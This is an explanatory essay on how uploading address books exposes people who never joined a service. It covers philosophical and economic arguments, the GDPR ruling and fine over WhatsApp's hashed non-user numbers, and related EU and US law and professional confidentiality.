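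Munch and Mainz argue in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that people do not usually wrong others by sharing information about themselves. In their opening example, Peter announces online that he has an inherited risk of heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, had kept the same result secret for years, and Peter's post reveals it.

Munch and Mainz then ask what a general duty to avoid such exposure would require. What a listener can infer depends on what the listener already knows, which the speaker usually can't tell. In another of their examples, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, and takes care not to mention his brother's health. The friend, who has read a lot of medical research, works out what is wrong. They argue that it would be unfair to hold Miles responsible for a mistake he couldn't reasonably have avoided. The twins may be a special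 case, because it is common knowledge that they share their genes.

This excuses Ana for the guess about Nora and Omar, which she could hardly have foreseen. It is a weaker excuse for uploading her address book, because she knows Nora's number is in it. It is weaker still for the service. Munch and Mainz accept that an organisation releasing a database has a duty to prevent re-identification, because professionals know the risks. A service that builds a program to find ties between non-members likewise knows what the address books will reveal.

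Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why telling a mother can differ from telling a company. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the kind of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which it passes between them. Friends expect to mention each other to their families. A company that stores Nora's number with everyone else's contacts is a different recipient from Ana and uses the number for a different purpose.

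It is hard to decide what the norms are. If common practice set them, giving apps access to an address book would be appropriate because so many people do it. A defender of the theory therefore has to judge whether a practice serves the people in a friendship, as well as how common it is.

Other scholars doubt that an analysis of privacy should start with the individual. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects work on the idea that groups have privacy interests too. Some supporters hold that a group can have a right to privacy beyond the sum of its members' rights. Suppose a program finds that twelve people form a close circle, and the circle is a support group for recovering addicts. Revealing any one tie might be harmless, but the pattern exposes all twelve people, and no single member could have authorised that.

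Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes the relation between a user and a company from the relations that data creates among the people it describes. Ana's consent covers only the first. Viljoen argues that companies profit mainly from what data reveals about whole populations, so the people affected should decide together which uses are legitimate. This addresses a problem that individual consent can't solve, but if the decision is made by vote, the four members in the seven-person example could outvote the three people who never joined.

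### The falling value of a refusal

Economists raise a related concern without assuming a right to privacy. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that a user who shares her data also reveals information about others. A person whose information has already been revealed this way has less reason to protect the rest, so she will give it up for a lower price.

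Suppose Ana would lose €10 if a company learned everything it wanted to know about her, and Nora would lose €100 if it learned everything it wanted to know about Nora. Ana's data reveals everything the company wants to know about Ana and, because the two women are close, 80% of what it wants to know about Nora. The company offers Ana €11 for her data, and she accepts.

Nora has now lost €80 without doing anything, and refusing to share can save her only the remaining €20. Joining an app run by the same company would be worth €25 to her but would reveal the rest of her information. She joins, because this now costs her only €20, whereas before Ana's sale it would have cost her €100 and she would have refused.

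| | Gain or loss compared with nobody sharing |
|---|---|
| Ana | +€1 |
| Nora | −€75 |
| The company, if full information about each is worth €30 to it | +€49 |
| Total | −€25 |

Everyone made a sensible choice, but together they are €25 worse off. Nora values her privacy as highly as before, but Ana's sale reduced how much of it she could protect by refusing. An observer who looked only at Nora's decision might wrongly conclude that she doesn't much care about privacy, since she gave up her data for an app worth €25.

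Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if nobody could trade data. They also propose passing data through a mediator, which can help. In the example, a mediator could try to remove whatever Ana's data reveals about Nora. That is harder with an address book, because the mediator would have to remove the tie between Ana and Nora itself.

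The 80% figure is invented, and the argument is much weaker if people's data reveals little about their friends. How much the data reveals about a tie depends on the tie. Ana's upload fully reveals her own tie to Nora, so Nora can't keep that tie private by staying off the service. But the service can't learn of Nora's friendship with Omar from Ana's contacts alone, so staying off still helps Nora keep that friendship private, though it helps less as the service gets better at guessing.

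### What evidence could settle, and what it couldn't

Measurements could resolve some of these disagreements. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example matters in practice only if single friendships often have large effects on real networks, and they relied on models of how networks grow. Researchers could also measure how much a friend's data lowers the value of refusing to share one's own, and how many people expect a service to combine their contacts with other people's.

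Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how accurate each guess was and where the data came from. Mainz can agree with Rumbold and Wilson on every detail of what Tim did and still disagree about whether he violated a right. They differ over who should bear the burden when information reveals more than its owner intended. Mainz places it on Jones, who could have talked less about his truck. Rumbold and Wilson would ask Tim to hold back if he had reason to think Jones wanted his politics kept private.

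The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, also question why problems such as discrimination and misinformation should come under privacy at all. If an employer guessed who Nora's friends are and rejected her because of them, for example, her real complaint might be about the rejection rather than the guess. Solove (2026) replies that privacy has no single core and covers a family of related problems, which changes over time. He thinks the definition matters a great deal, because a narrow one can leave people with too little legal protection, or none.

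## What rights does the law give people whose contacts were uploaded by others?

In the European Union, Nora can ask a company what it holds about her even though she never signed up. The main law there, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and protects anyone a company could identify. In the United States, her rights depend on where she lives, and even California's law doesn't fully cover data that came from someone else.

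### Ana's address book and the company's copy

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Data about Nora qualifies even without her name if someone could single her out by means they are reasonably likely to use, and her phone number makes that easy.

The regulation exempts people acting for purely personal or household reasons, and its introductory text gives keeping addresses as an example. Ana therefore needs no legal justification for having Nora's number on her phone. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so a service that copies Ana's address book has its own duties to Nora.

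It is less clear whether Ana's upload is still a household matter. In 2003, under an older law, the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish woman who had put details of fellow church volunteers on a public web page. Sending an address book to one company is very different from publishing people's details to everyone online.

WhatsApp also tried to avoid these duties. According to The Journal (2021), it told the Irish regulator that it handled non-users' numbers only as a processor, a company that acts on someone else's instructions, in this case its users'. The regulator found that WhatsApp was the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data and has most of the duties. If the regulator had accepted WhatsApp's argument, the controllers would have been people like Ana, whom the household exemption mostly protects, and Nora would have had almost nobody to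 complain to.

Meta could make the same argument about the pages its assistant Muse keeps on users' friends, since Meta says users choose what to share. The WhatsApp finding suggests that this choice wouldn't be enough if Meta decides what the pages contain and how often Muse updates them.

### What can justify keeping a non-member's number?

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Ana's consent doesn't count as Nora's, and Nora has no contract with the service. In practice that leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the company to show that it needs the data for a reasonable purpose and that Nora's interests don't outweigh that purpose.

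Belgium's data protection authority applied this test in May 2020, when it fined the social site Twoo €50,000 over invitations to members' contacts. It held that members couldn't consent on behalf of the people in their address books, and that legitimate interests didn't justify storing non-members' details for invitations. A site could briefly compare a member's contacts with its own list of members if it then deleted the rest. That would let Ana find Ben without the service keeping anything about Nora.

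Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Facebook's friend finder in January 2016 under unfair competition law. A consumer organisation had sued over the version Facebook used in 2010. The court held that Facebook's invitation emails to non-members were unlawful advertising because the recipients hadn't agreed to receive them. A member had triggered each email, but the court treated it as Facebook's own advertisement. It also found that Facebook had misled members about what it would do with their address books. The case led to a ban on these practices, not a fine.

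In 2022, Italy's regulator fined the company behind the audio chat app Clubhouse €2 million, partly for explaining too little about how it used data on members and their friends. The regulator's other complaints concerned recordings and profiling, so most of the fine may have been unrelated to contacts.

### Hashed numbers can still be a social graph

The most detailed ruling on non-members concerns WhatsApp. After complaints from users and non-users, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether the company had told people enough about what it did with their data.

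WhatsApp turned non-users' phone numbers into "lossy" hashes, which are shortened so that several numbers can produce the same one. It then deleted the numbers but kept a table linking each hash to the users who had uploaded a matching number. If the service in the seven-person example worked this way, its table would look like this:

| Hash made from | Users linked to it |
|---|---|
| Nora's number | Ana, Ben, Carla |
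| Omar's number | Ana, Ben, Dev |
| Pia's number | Dev |

When Nora joined, the service would hash her number, find the three users linked to that hash and send a coded notification to their phones. Each phone would then check whether Nora was in its address book.

WhatsApp argued that at least 16 phone numbers shared each hash, so nobody could work out which person it stood for. The Irish regulator accepted in its draft decision that the hashes were not personal data, which reduced its planned fine for failing to inform non-users from €75–100 million to €30–50 million.

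Six other national regulators objected to this finding. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings the EU's regulators together, and it sided with the six. It found that in many cases a hash would correspond to fewer than 16 numbers, or only one, partly because some of the possible numbers probably don't belong to anyone.

A simple calculation supports this. The hash was 39 bits long, which allows about 550 billion values, and Hagen and colleagues counted only about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide. If the hashing assigned values at random, about 81% of those numbers would have a unique hash. WhatsApp's exact procedure isn't public, so the true share may differ.

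Even when several numbers share a hash, the company can rule some out. If 16 numbers could have produced Nora's hash and 15 belong to WhatsApp users, the last one must be hers. The Dutch regulator added that someone could build a table of hashes for all 54 million Dutch mobile numbers in about three minutes on 2017 hardware.

The links between users and hashes can also identify people. The Board called these links a "topological signature" that becomes fairly unique as the network grows. Suppose Nora shares a hash with a stranger in Portugal. The users linked to that hash would fall into two groups with few friendships between them, and anyone who could see those friendships could tell which group was Nora's. The same weakness lets an attacker identify people in a graph without names.

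WhatsApp objected that nobody had explained why it would want to identify non-users. The Board replied that motive doesn't matter if the company has the technical ability to identify them.

The Irish regulator objected more convincingly that many of the proposed attacks were circular, because an attacker had to know the phone number already to find its hash. It also warned that if any risk of identification made data personal, hardly any data would count as anonymous.

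But an attacker who has Nora's number may want to know who her friends are. The Dutch regulator gave the example of police who ask WhatsApp to hash a suspect's number and name every user linked to it. The police would learn nothing new about the number but would get a list of possible associates. The circularity therefore matters less for a social graph than for an ordinary list of hashed numbers.

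The Board concluded that the table was personal data and that WhatsApp had failed to inform non-users about the hashes as well as the original numbers.

The German regulator argued that WhatsApp had no legal ground for keeping the table. The Hungarian regulator proposed that WhatsApp could periodically check users' address books against its list of members, without permanently storing anything about non-users. The Board found that it had too little evidence to decide either point, because the Irish inquiry had looked only at what WhatsApp told people.

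### The €225 million fine is still in dispute

The Board also told the Irish regulator to raise the fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* imposed a €225 million fine, a reprimand and an order to make specific changes. The fine covers failures towards users and non-users.

WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision at the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022 without considering whether WhatsApp had broken the law. The General Court held that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the final Irish decision in a national court. On 10 February 2026, the EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling, holding that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly because it bound the Irish regulator and left it no discretion (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026).

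The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp infringed the GDPR. The February judgment was about who may sue and where, so the finding that hashed numbers can be personal data stands for now.

### How would Nora find out?

When a company gets someone's data from another source, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person what data it has, why, and where the data came from, normally within a month. Without this information, people might not know which companies to ask about their data.

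The company could inform Nora by text, but the message might look like the invitations that the German court banned, particularly if it included a link for joining. The GDPR exempts a company from contacting people if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided the company takes other suitable steps, such as publishing the information.

A notice on a website is easy to miss. In the WhatsApp case, the Hungarian regulator objected that non-users might not have heard of the service and couldn't be expected to read its website. Ana is better placed to tell Nora, but under the household exemption she usually has no legal duty to do so.

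### Is a guessed friendship personal data?

If the service records that Nora and Omar probably know each other, and it can identify them, that record very likely counts as personal data about both of them. No court seems to have ruled on an inferred friendship.

The best support for treating a guessed friendship as personal data about both people, even when the guess is wrong, comes from a 2017 case about Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. The Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were personal data because opinions and assessments count as well as facts. It also held that the same information can relate to more than one person, since the comments concerned both Nowak and the examiner.

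An earlier ruling limits this. In 2014 the court held that the legal analysis in an applicant's immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A company might therefore argue that Nora has a right to see its conclusion but not the calculation behind it.

None of this applies to a guess the service could make but hasn't. In that case, Nora's rights cover the address-book entries the service could use to infer the tie.

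### Seeing, correcting and deleting a shared tie

Nora can ask for a copy of her data and any available information about its source. A full answer would name Ana, Ben and Carla, and one of them might be hiding their contact with Nora from a violent partner. Under the GDPR, the copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, so the service may have to leave out some names, though it can't use this as a reason to tell her nothing.

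The service also has to check that the number is Nora's, for example by texting her a code. Without that check, anyone could find out who had saved a stranger's number.

Correcting a guess is harder than correcting a misspelt name. If the service has recorded that Nora and Omar are friends and they aren't, Nora can ask it to correct the record. But if it has recorded a 40% chance that they're friends, it could reply that the record accurately reports its estimate. Nora may also have to reveal more about herself to prove that she doesn't know Omar.

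Deletion may be more useful to her. If the service relies on legitimate interests, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the service must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Deleting the guess would also remove it from Omar's data, but he would rarely lose anything. The tie to Ana is different because Ana may want the service to tell her if Nora joins. The GDPR has no simple rule for when two people want opposite things done with the same tie.

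Deleting Nora's number from the service doesn't delete it from Ana's phone, so the app could upload it again the next day. To prevent that, and to stop the company from building a larger record of her, Nora would have to let it keep some form of the number on a block list.

### The EU has not narrowed the definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing the definition of personal data. Under the change, information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if someone else could.

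The change might not have helped WhatsApp, because the Board found that WhatsApp itself could single people out. It would matter more to a company that bought the hashed table or a researcher who received a graph without names. The Court of Justice had already moved partly in this direction in September 2025, when it ruled that data under a pseudonym isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. But Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that a recipient with a second, named graph could identify many people, so whether the data counts as personal could change as soon as the recipient got new data.

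The EU's data protection authorities opposed the proposal. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports their view that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". On 21 October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The proposal was not yet law, and talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

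Another part of the package could affect Nora even if the definition stays the same. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states support simpler rules on informing people in some "low risk" situations. If the final law applied these rules to data supplied by someone else, companies would have less reason to tell Nora about an upload.

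### What is different in the United States?

The United States has mostly left general privacy law to the states. California's law gives rights to every resident, so Nora would not have to be a customer. The law expressly counts inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business made them itself, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

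The law describes profiles in terms of things like preferences, behaviour and attitudes, so an inferred friendship fits less neatly than a guess about Nora's politics would. A friendship might still qualify under the broader part of the definition, which covers information that relates to a person.

Nora could ask to see the number the service holds for her and to correct it if it was wrong, but she would have a much weaker case for having it deleted. California residents can ask a business to delete information that it collected from them, and the service collected Nora's number from Ana.

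A newer California law lets residents make a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker, and brokers had to begin acting on these requests in August 2026. The law covers businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so it doesn't cover a social network that uses contacts only for its own friend suggestions.

Two older cases also protected the uploader more than the people in the address book. In 2013 the social app Path paid $800,000 to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. The agency accused Path of copying users' address books without their permission, but the penalty was for collecting children's data without their parents' consent. In 2015 LinkedIn agreed to pay $13 million over repeated invitation emails to users' contacts. That money was for the users whose names LinkedIn had put on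 the emails, not the people who received them.

### Doctors and lawyers who upload their contacts

Suppose Dev is a psychiatrist and Pia and Omar are his patients. Part of his address book is then a list of psychiatric patients. Because he keeps those entries for work, the GDPR's household exemption does not cover them, and he needs his own legal ground for giving them to an app.

A doctor or lawyer who uploads his contacts may breach his duty of confidentiality. In Germany, revealing a patient's or client's secret without authority can carry up to a year in prison, and the fact that someone is a patient can itself be a secret. German law lets professionals share necessary information with companies that help them do their work, such as an IT provider, but a messaging app that collects contacts to suggest friends probably wouldn't qualify.

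The New York State Bar Association said in 2022 that lawyers whose contacts include clients with confidential identities may not give an app access to those contacts without the clients' consent. They may do so only if they conclude that no human will see the information and that the company won't sell it or pass it on. Private set intersection and secure hardware could help a lawyer meet those conditions, but an ordinary upload used for friend suggestions could fail them. Kashmir Hill's report about a psychiatrist's patients suggests that the information could get out even if no employee read the list, because the service might recommend one patient to another as a friend.
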